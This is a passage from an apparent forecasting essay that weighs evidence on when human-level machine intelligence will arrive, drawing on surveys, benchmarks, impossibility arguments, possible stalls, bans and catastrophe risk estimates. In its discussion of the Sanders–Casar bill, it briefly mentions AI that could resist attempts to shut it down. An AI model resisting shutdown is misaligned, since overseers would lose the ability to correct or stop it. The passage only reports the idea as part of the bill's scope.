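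AI researchers have also pushed back their dates for particular tasks. AI Impacts asked about the same 18 tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and for 15 of them, respondents in the two later surveys gave later dates than those in 2016. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and finds that AI had still not mastered folding laundry or playing the video game *Angry Birds* by early 2023, but it judges the researchers' forecasts about right overall.

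A review on the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. This is compatible with Asterisk's conclusion, which averaged over many kinds of tasks. AI learned to handle language earlier than expected and laundry later, so a researcher could be about right on average while misjudging both.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Short-term forecasts are a cleaner test, because the outcome is known while people still remember why they answered as they did. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast, around the start of 2025, where AI would stand at the end of that year. AI Digest ran the survey, and most respondents found it through AI Digest's X posts and newsletter. Most were junior, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI respondents did.

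| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
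| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some starting values were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% by the time some people answered, and the revenue figure was based on OpenAI's numbers from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even from that base, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents expected would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion.

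The forecasters were close on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and slightly too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

Todd scored forecasts from a wider set of people over 18 months, to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. Expecting the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have worked well. Most forecasters thought AI would need until the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, but it did so in April. On LiveCodeBench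 Pro, a set of programming problems, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was well above the average forecast, but AI scored 53% a year before then.

Todd's early forecasts were often too slow, and Todd gives two reasons. First, progress sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new. Second, Todd initially misread low scores. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem, just as going from 10% to 20% does, so a system that has made the smaller gain may be about to improve steeply.

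Scoring forecasts before they fall due favours Todd's conclusion, though. A forecast for 2030 has already proved too slow if AI has passed the expected level, but it can't be proved too fast until 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The questions in Epoch AI's review all fell due at the same time, which avoids this problem, and the error there was smaller and less consistent. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

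Forecasters on all sides have been too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. When he asked how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027, their ranges were so narrow and differed so much that at most half could be right, whatever the result.

### Present systems and the HLMI definition

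AI now solves hard, well-defined mathematics problems that no person had solved, so it meets the "better" part of the HLMI definition on such problems. Todd reports that it had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

It is less clear that it meets the "unaided" part. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge chose which directions to explore, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge's choices still mattered, though much less towards the end, when he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him. He does not yet understand every part of the proof. A person may also have solved the problem without AI. On the day Alpöge released the proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are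 still checking it.

AI is much further from the standard in physical work. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid body in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a system built mainly to work with text, and purpose-built robot software may do better. But failing about two jobs in five would be unacceptable in a human worker, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes a real building site difficult.

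Open-ended work is hard to score. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof suggests one reason for the gap. Lean can check within minutes whether a step is valid, so developers can train on millions of attempts and discard every failure, but no program can check whether someone has managed a school well. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. That matters for jobs but not for HLMI, whose definition ignores adoption.

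Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that the intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding. A result in forecasting suggests that AI's abilities are broader. In September 2026 two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Forecasting politics and markets takes broad knowledge and judgement, and is very different from proving theorems. But each question ends in a definite answer, so the result, like the proof, is evidence about work that can be checked.

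### What laboratory leaders expect

The heads of the leading AI companies give the earliest dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that they expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most of the panel's experts reject dates that early. The year 2026 is nearly over, and no machine meets the definition of HLMI.

The leaders have not moved their forecasts later. In October 2026, *'It's Soon'* in The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. A November 2026 item on Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028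 a 65% shot*, reported that Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. Neither forecast includes physical work in the way that HLMI does.

Leaders of AI companies know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but they also use their forecasts to raise money and recruit staff. To allow for their optimism, Todd assumes that things take up to three times as long as they say. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would then put AGI no later than 2035. Todd based this allowance on promises about the next few months, however, so it may not apply to a much broader goal. Even if AGI took ten times as long as Hassabis expects, it would still arrive by 2056. He could be wrong about 2100 only if something blocked progress for most of the century.

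### From errors on tasks to a date

HLMI requires AI to do every task, so a 24-year error in forecasting when AI would solve a Millennium problem does not move the date of HLMI by 24 years. Proving theorems early does not by itself enable a machine to wire a house. Grace and colleagues plotted four of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey on a longer time scale than the rest: wiring a house, writing a machine learning paper, proving publishable theorems and solving a problem like the Millennium ones. AI has now solved a problem of that last kind and is producing new theorems in large numbers. These results do not change the expected date of HLMI for someone who thinks the physical tasks will come last.

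The researchers don't seem to derive their HLMI date from their dates for individual tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their dates for the 32 tasks in both moved an average of one year earlier, while their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Between 2023 and 2024, their HLMI date moved another five years earlier, while their date for solving a Millennium problem moved about four years later. By then they expected HLMI 12 years before AI could solve a Millennium problem, even though HLMI includes that ability.

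Accurate forecasts for the coming year don't settle when HLMI will arrive. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still have very different timelines. Epoch AI's example is Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who at the time expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects it to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how closely benchmarks track progress towards HLMI.

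These errors matter most for the forecasts of people who doubted AI's progress in intellectual work. When the 2023 FAOL respondents named the occupations that machines would master last, they most often chose computing, mathematics and the sciences, where forecasts have since proved too late by the widest margin. Those respondents had weaker grounds for a late date than they thought, which is a reason to trust the FAOL figures less than the HLMI ones. The events of 2026 give much less reason to revise the forecasts of respondents who named healthcare.

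A rough calculation shows how much this could add to the estimate for 2100. The 2023 wave puts the chance of HLMI by then at about 77%, which leaves 23 points of doubt. If half of that doubt concerned intellectual work, and the recent results should remove half of that part, the estimate would rise to about 83%. It would rise to about 88% if all of the doubt concerned intellectual work, and stay at 77% if none did. AI Impacts didn't ask respondents what their doubts were about, so any split is a guess, but errors on tasks alone would probably add between 0 and 12 points.

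## Ways human-level AI could fail to arrive without a catastrophe

Even without a catastrophe, human-level AI might not arrive by 2100. It could be impossible or far too hard to build, research could stall, or people could decide to stop pursuing it. Responses to the 2023 wave of ESPAI implied about a 23% chance that HLMI would not arrive by 2100, although respondents were told to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. Most of that 23% should therefore reflect the possibilities above.

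The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), argued that human-level AI will come before long "absent defeaters". He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and named disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He kept the definition narrow because a claim that AI will come unless something stops it would be nearly empty. A law against the research is a defeater, but a lack of human ability is not. Chalmers admitted that limited resources could count either way.

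Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter lists four things that could slow progress: an end to Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination. They weigh these against better hardware and algorithms, larger datasets, advances in neuroscience and the money to be made. Neither expert opinion nor extrapolating from trends had been a reliable way to predict AI, so they distrusted anyone confident that human-level AI would come soon or that it was very far off, and gave it a significant probability this century. Assuming no catastrophe rules out only disasters from Chalmers's list and only societal collapse from theirs.

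### Brain emulation and evolution

Chalmers's main argument that human-level AI is possible uses whole brain emulation and has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. An emulation of it would be human-level AI.

Chalmers bases the first premise on biology, since every organ seems to consist of parts that obey physical laws. For the second, he argues that a computer could in principle emulate any machine by simulating its microscopic physics closely enough, and that scientists keep getting better at simulating living things. The third is true almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He can therefore set aside the philosopher John Searle's objection that an emulation might behave intelligently without having a mind. The objection doesn't affect the surveys either, because they define human-level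 AI by what a machine can do.

The second premise is the weak one for a forecast about 2100, because Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", and he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. He thought the main bottleneck was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

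Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation breaks the task into scanning a brain, turning the scans into a working model, and running the model on a computer. They estimated that running the model would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if it reproduced only the firing of neurons, and about 10²⁵ if it also reproduced the chemistry inside them. Supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2022, so computing power is no longer the obstacle to the simplest kind of emulation.

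Scanning is still far from what emulating a human brain would require. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The step from worm to fly was a 460-fold increase and took 38 years, and the step from fly to human would be a further increase of about 620,000-fold. At the same exponential pace, that would take another 83 years and produce a complete human map around 2107. This estimate rests on only two data points, and software now does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand, so the work may well go faster. But the calculation gives no reason to expect emulation alone to produce human-level AI this century.

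A map of a brain's wiring is also not a working model of the brain. Skeptic objected to the whole approach, arguing that scientists had studied the roundworm's nervous system exhaustively without producing a computer model of it, and had no realistic model even of a single synapse, the junction between two neurons. Research on the fly has since partly answered this objection. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from the fly's wiring, with every neuron obeying the same basic rules, and correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly start feeding. Predicting a feeding reflex is far from reproducing a mind, but the result suggests that a model can leave out much of the biology and still be useful.

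Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He recognised that evolution might have needed enormous luck, an objection that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom developed in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would find that evolution had succeeded here even if it had failed on a billion other planets. Evolution's success on Earth therefore shows that physical processes can produce human-level intelligence, but not that the task is easy enough to finish by a given date.

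### Claims of impossibility

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that general machine intelligence is impossible. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, and that the human mind depends on a system even more complex than the weather. In their view, nobody can model such a system accurately enough to reproduce its behavior, however much computing power or data they have.

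Chalmers's reply to earlier critics partly answers Landgrebe and Smith's argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules, and the physicist Roger Penrose holds that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that both views allow that the brain is a mechanism, so engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that such a device would not be a computer, but the surveys ask about machines in general.

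A more direct objection is that a machine doesn't need an exact model of anyone's brain to do a person's job. Weather programs can't predict next month's weather, but they can simulate realistic storms. Today's language models contain no model of the brain. One of the book's chapters is titled "Why machines will not master human language", yet by 2025 people were mistaking GPT-4.5 for a person in most five-minute conversations. Passing for a person for five minutes doesn't show mastery of language, but it is much more than one would expect if machines were incapable of that mastery in principle.

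Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a narrower claim, and one with a proof. They accept that human-level AI is possible in principle but hold that building it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data is a situation together with what a person did in it. From these samples she has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, for which

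Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε

Here s is a new situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in s. The fraction is the score she would get by choosing at random, and ε is a small margin. She only has to do slightly better than chance, and not every time. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that the task is still NP-hard. If an efficient method could always do it, there would also be efficient methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

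The proof shows that Dr. Ingenia's method could solve another problem already known to be hard. In that problem, one is given inputs with yes-or-no labels and must tell whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia's method existed, one could run it on the labelled inputs and check whether the program it found did better than chance.

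Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this step. The known hard problem allows labelled inputs from almost any source, including one that scrambles its labels with a cryptographic code. Dr. Ingenia's samples come from people, whose behaviour is highly structured. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on scrambled labels. It would then not solve the hard problem, so the proof would not apply to it.

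Guerzhoy put other tasks into the same proof to show that the argument had gone wrong. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, though computers have done it well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can learn *everything* efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

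Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof, but Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, so the proof's conclusion could still be true. The proof could conceivably be repaired, but that would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Even a repaired proof would not rule out other routes to human-level AI. Dr. Ingenia learns from samples of what people do, whereas developers now also train AI by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. A brain emulation would not have to learn its abilities at all.

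Two other results have the same weakness, because they concern the hardest cases one can construct. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) argues from the theory of computation that finding proofs is inherently difficult. For most of the formal systems that mathematicians use, no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. But mathematicians have never had such a method either. They look for proofs of particular statements that interest them, and AI can now help, as it did when a mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

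Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate, and it reasons at *human level* if it always does at least as well as a person. The proofs are closely related to Turing's work on whether programs halt. Suppose a program asks the system "Will this program run forever?" and stops only if the answer is yes. Either answer would be false, because the program stops if the system says yes and runs forever if it says no, so an accurate system has to decline. A person who trusts the system can work out that it will decline and that the program will therefore run forever, which answers a question the system can't.

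The person solves a problem that the system can't, but human workers aren't accurate in the theorem's sense, since all of them sometimes make false claims. A machine that made mistakes a little less often than a surgeon or an accountant would satisfy AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, at least on any natural reading of "task", and the theorem doesn't rule out such a machine.

None of these arguments justifies more than a few percentage points of doubt about 2100. That agrees with the recent polls, in which few respondents chose "never", and with Cybernews's October poll, in which 3.9% of researchers thought AGI unachievable. Doubt is more common when researchers are asked whether AGI is inevitable. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) describes, 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed, though someone can deny that AGI is inevitable while thinking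 it very likely.

### Could progress stall?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report with an accompanying survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder. More than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same about large language models.

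Coverage at the time treated this as a sign that AI progress was slowing. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* wrongly described the performance of the best models as having plateaued. Between December 2024 and February 2026, METR's time horizon for the best model rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours.

But the AAAI respondents could still be right, because they answered a question about *scaling*, and developers have done more than scale. Since late 2024 they have trained models to reason at length before answering, with large amounts of trial and error on problems whose answers can be checked. The results of 2026 therefore leave open whether the methods of early 2025 would have been enough with bigger models alone. They do show that the field found further improvements quickly, which matters more for a forecast about 2100.

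Researchers still disagree about whether today's methods are enough to reach AGI. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll, 19.4% said they are, 26.2% said they might be, and just over half thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which covers the same poll, reports that 69.6% think *superintelligence* needs one. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, but 74 years is a long time for one to happen, given that the field went from its founding workshop to its present state in 70.

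The inputs to AI research do have limits:

- **Money.** If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the price tripled every year, then after 11 years it would cost $177 trillion, more than the whole world produces in a year. Growth in spending has to slow down in the 2030s at the latest, and after that developers will depend on cheaper chips and better methods.
- **Energy.** TechSpot reported in 2025 that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were securing deals for nuclear power to run their data centres. Power stations take years to build, so shortages can delay progress. The AI Futures Project's model allows for them and still puts its main milestones within a decade.
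- **Data.** In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text some time between 2026 and 2032. Models can now generate their own practice material in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The limit matters more in fields where it can't.
- **Ideas.** The easy discoveries come first, so each further advance may need more researchers than the last. AI might supply them.

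The argument about ideas has changed most in 2026. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes a debate over whether progress is about to accelerate because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are automating AI research. Among the researchers Cybernews polled, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, 21.4% expected this within two years, and 2.9% thought it would never happen. If the first two groups are right, a shortage of human researchers will not stop the field, although AI systems doing the research would also be limited by chips and power.

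A stall would have to last for decades to make human-level AI unlikely by 2100. Suppose that HLMI has not arrived by 2040 and that progress then slows sharply, leaving a 1% chance of success in each later year. The probability that HLMI arrives between 2040 and 2100 is then 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. At 3% a year it is 84%. At 0.2% a year, roughly what Davidson's 2021 model implies for the decades after 2036, it is 11%. The field's earlier slumps, in the 1970s and around 1990, each lasted less than a decade, and far more people and money are now at work on the problem.

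Such a stall is easiest to imagine in physical work. Robots can't practise millions of times a day on real houses and patients, and the AAAI panel thought AI still lacked a deep understanding of physical reality. If AI did all office work by 2035 but machines still couldn't rewire an old house in 2100, HLMI would not have arrived. It would be odd for that gap to last so long, though, because AI that could do all office work could also do robotics research.

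### Slowdowns and bans

Until recently, few forecasters paid much attention to the chance that people would decide to stop developing AI. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began asking for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called "racing forward at all costs" absurd. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in protest at what he saw as a race with OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent auditors and international cooperation on common rules, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*.

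The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt the development of "advanced" AI in the United States until a new federal regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligent AI permanently. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, as Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports. Other polls found less support for similar ideas, but still more support than opposition:

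| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 US adults | 55% say slowing AI would be good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% want it faster |
| Politico, September | Adults in six Western countries | 45% to 51% in each favour a pause, 30% to 40% favour going on |

The first row comes from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the second from Interfax and the third from Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

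AI researchers lean the same way. In Cybernews's October 2026 poll, 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. The first two groups add up to 54.9%, but the poll is so small that the true share could be below half even among the kind of people who answered. The result is also not evidence of a reversal since the AAAI survey, in which 70% opposed halting AGI research, because most of the 54.9% wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

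Halving the speed of research for the rest of the century would lower the probability of human-level AI by 2100 more than a complete halt of 20 years. The 2024 wave of ESPAI implies about an 82% chance of HLMI by 2100. A five-year halt would take only one or two points off this, because the curve is nearly flat by the end of the century, and a 20-year halt would take off about seven. If research ran at half its normal speed from now on, the 74 years to 2100 would produce as much progress as 37 years otherwise would, so the probability by 2100 would be what the curve now gives for 2063, roughly two-thirds. Most 2026 proposals are for a pause or a slowdown, so even if governments adopted them, human-level AI this century would remain more likely than not.

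A ban would prevent human-level AI by 2100 only if it lasted until then. The permanent part of the Sanders–Casar bill wouldn't ban human-level AI, because it covers only AI that can both surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. A machine that did every job better than people and switched off when told to would seem to be legal. The bill would also bind only developers in the United States, and President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain the lead.

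A wider ban would need most of the world's governments to agree and keep agreeing for 74 years. Some arms treaties have lasted more than fifty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme in breach of it for more than fifteen years. Human-level AI would be harder to give up than either kind of weapon because it would also be very useful in peacetime.

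Human-level AI would also become easier to build in secret. If the price of computation halved only once every five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in fifty years. Governments could enforce a ban in 2030 by policing a handful of companies, but by the 2070s they would have to police thousands of laboratories unless they also restricted chips. A lasting ban is possible, particularly after a frightening accident, but the enthusiasm for one in September 2026 is weak evidence that it will happen, because opinion moved quickly that month and could move back.

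Whether such a ban belongs in the forecast depends on how the condition is worded. Chalmers's condition excludes it, because he assumes there are no defeaters and counts active prevention as one, while Sandberg and Bostrom's wording includes it. The ESPAI wording is less clear, because scientists in every field increasingly rely on AI. A ban strict enough to hold for decades might slow all of them, although its supporters would not call that a negative disruption.

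The more natural reading of the condition is that a deliberate ban doesn't count as a disruption, and that the conditional forecast should allow for one. If human-level AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 without a ban and no chance under one, a 10% chance of a ban that lasts until 2100 lowers the overall chance to 81%, and a 3% chance lowers it to about 87%. If the ban followed a disaster caused by AI, respondents would also have to decide whether that disaster was a catastrophe already excluded by the condition.

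## How likely a catastrophe that stops AI research is

Unlike a ban, a catastrophe could stop AI research against everyone's wishes. The HLMI question excluded that possibility, so a forecast that includes it needs an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. Researchers have published many estimates, but for events of very different sizes, and most of those events would not keep people from building human-level AI by 2100.

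### Which disasters would stop research

Human extinction would permanently end AI research, and so would a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recovered. A collapse that took a century to undo would matter just as much for a forecast about 2100. Late in the century, a much shorter collapse would be enough, since 25 years of rebuilding after a war in 2080 would also run past 2100.

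A nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic would more likely delay research by years or decades. The delay would depend on who died as well as how many. Many leading AI companies are headquartered around San Francisco, so a war that hit American cities would damage the field more than the share of the world's people killed would suggest. Indirect deaths could also far outnumber direct ones. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot blocking the sun could cause more than 2 billion famine deaths after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

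Losing the leading chip factories would kill few people but would directly hinder AI development. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, largely in Taiwan, where a blockade, an invasion or an earthquake could stop production. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, with its engineers and suppliers intact. Replacing the Taiwanese factories after a war would surely take longer. Researchers could still use the chips already in their data centres and keep improving their algorithms. Estimates of global catastrophe risk leave this event out because they define catastrophes by death toll.

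Many events that people call catastrophes would barely slow AI research. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet OpenAI published GPT-3 during the first wave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continue. But "catastrophic" there could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold when it asked the LEAP panel how likely AI was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event. The median expert gave that a 62% chance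 by 2050. Such an event might lead governments to restrict AI, but it would not itself stop AI research.

### How quickly research recovers

Forecasters usually define a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. History may contain no such event, so it is only a partial guide to recovery. According to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over several decades.

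The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. British and American engineers built some of the first electronic computers for the war effort. Output per person in West Germany and Japan had returned to its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. The Black Death was much worse for the places it reached, and England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century. Even so, rulers founded universities in Prague, Kraków and Vienna within twenty years of the plague's arrival.

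Research can also collapse without many deaths. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russian spending on science fell by roughly three-quarters within a few years and was still well below its Soviet level two decades later. This hardly affected the world's progress in computing, because other countries were doing the work. In a global disaster, no country could continue the work undisturbed.

Recovery could be quick because knowledge is now very hard to destroy. Copies of textbooks, papers and trained models sit on millions of disks, and survivors would know that AI works, which the pioneers of 1956 did not. But advanced chips depend on an unusually fragile industry, which could slow recovery. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on thousands of suppliers. Survivors short of food and electricity would also have more urgent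 things to rebuild. If nine-tenths of humanity survived, a delay of some years to a few decades seems more likely than a permanent stop, but there is no precedent to test that guess against.

### Estimates from 2008 to 2026

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports guesses from people attending a conference on such risks in Oxford. Their median chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The median was 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (which still do not exist), 4% for wars of all kinds, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The median chance that wars would kill at least a billion people was 30%. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero.

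In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten, by engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and by nuclear war at one in a thousand. By existential catastrophe he means "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. This definition fits the question here fairly well, except that AI research could continue under a tyranny. Ord warned that any of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

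The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked separately about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 people left. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' answers by cause:

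| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

In these forecasts, a nuclear catastrophe is about 54 times as likely as nuclear extinction. The ratio is 150 for pathogens and less than six for AI. Nearly all the non-AI catastrophes that superforecasters expect would therefore leave many survivors, and their effect on AI research would depend on how well society recovered. The superforecasters gave a catastrophe from any cause a 3.85% chance by 2050, so more than half of the risk falls in the second half of the century.

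The pathogen figures have a weaker basis than the others. The organisers feared that written arguments might help someone plan an attack, so they asked the pathogen questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 73 superforecasters and only seven specialists in biological risk answered the later survey. They think the specialists were probably more worried than the field as a whole, because the institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with existential risk. They also count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the whole tournament. Hadshar reverses these totals, which must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

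In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about catastrophes on the tournament's scale under two assumptions about AI. Assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical work by 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Assuming that AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 2% and attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of roughly 7%.

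The risk from other causes can be estimated by treating AI as one independent danger among several. The chance of getting through the century safely is then the chance of escaping an AI catastrophe multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others, so

other causes = 1 − (1 − total) ÷ (1 − AI)

For the superforecasters' catastrophe figures, this gives 1 − 0.9095 ÷ 0.9787, or about 7%.

| Estimate | Event | Any cause | AI | Other causes |
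|---|---|---|---|---|
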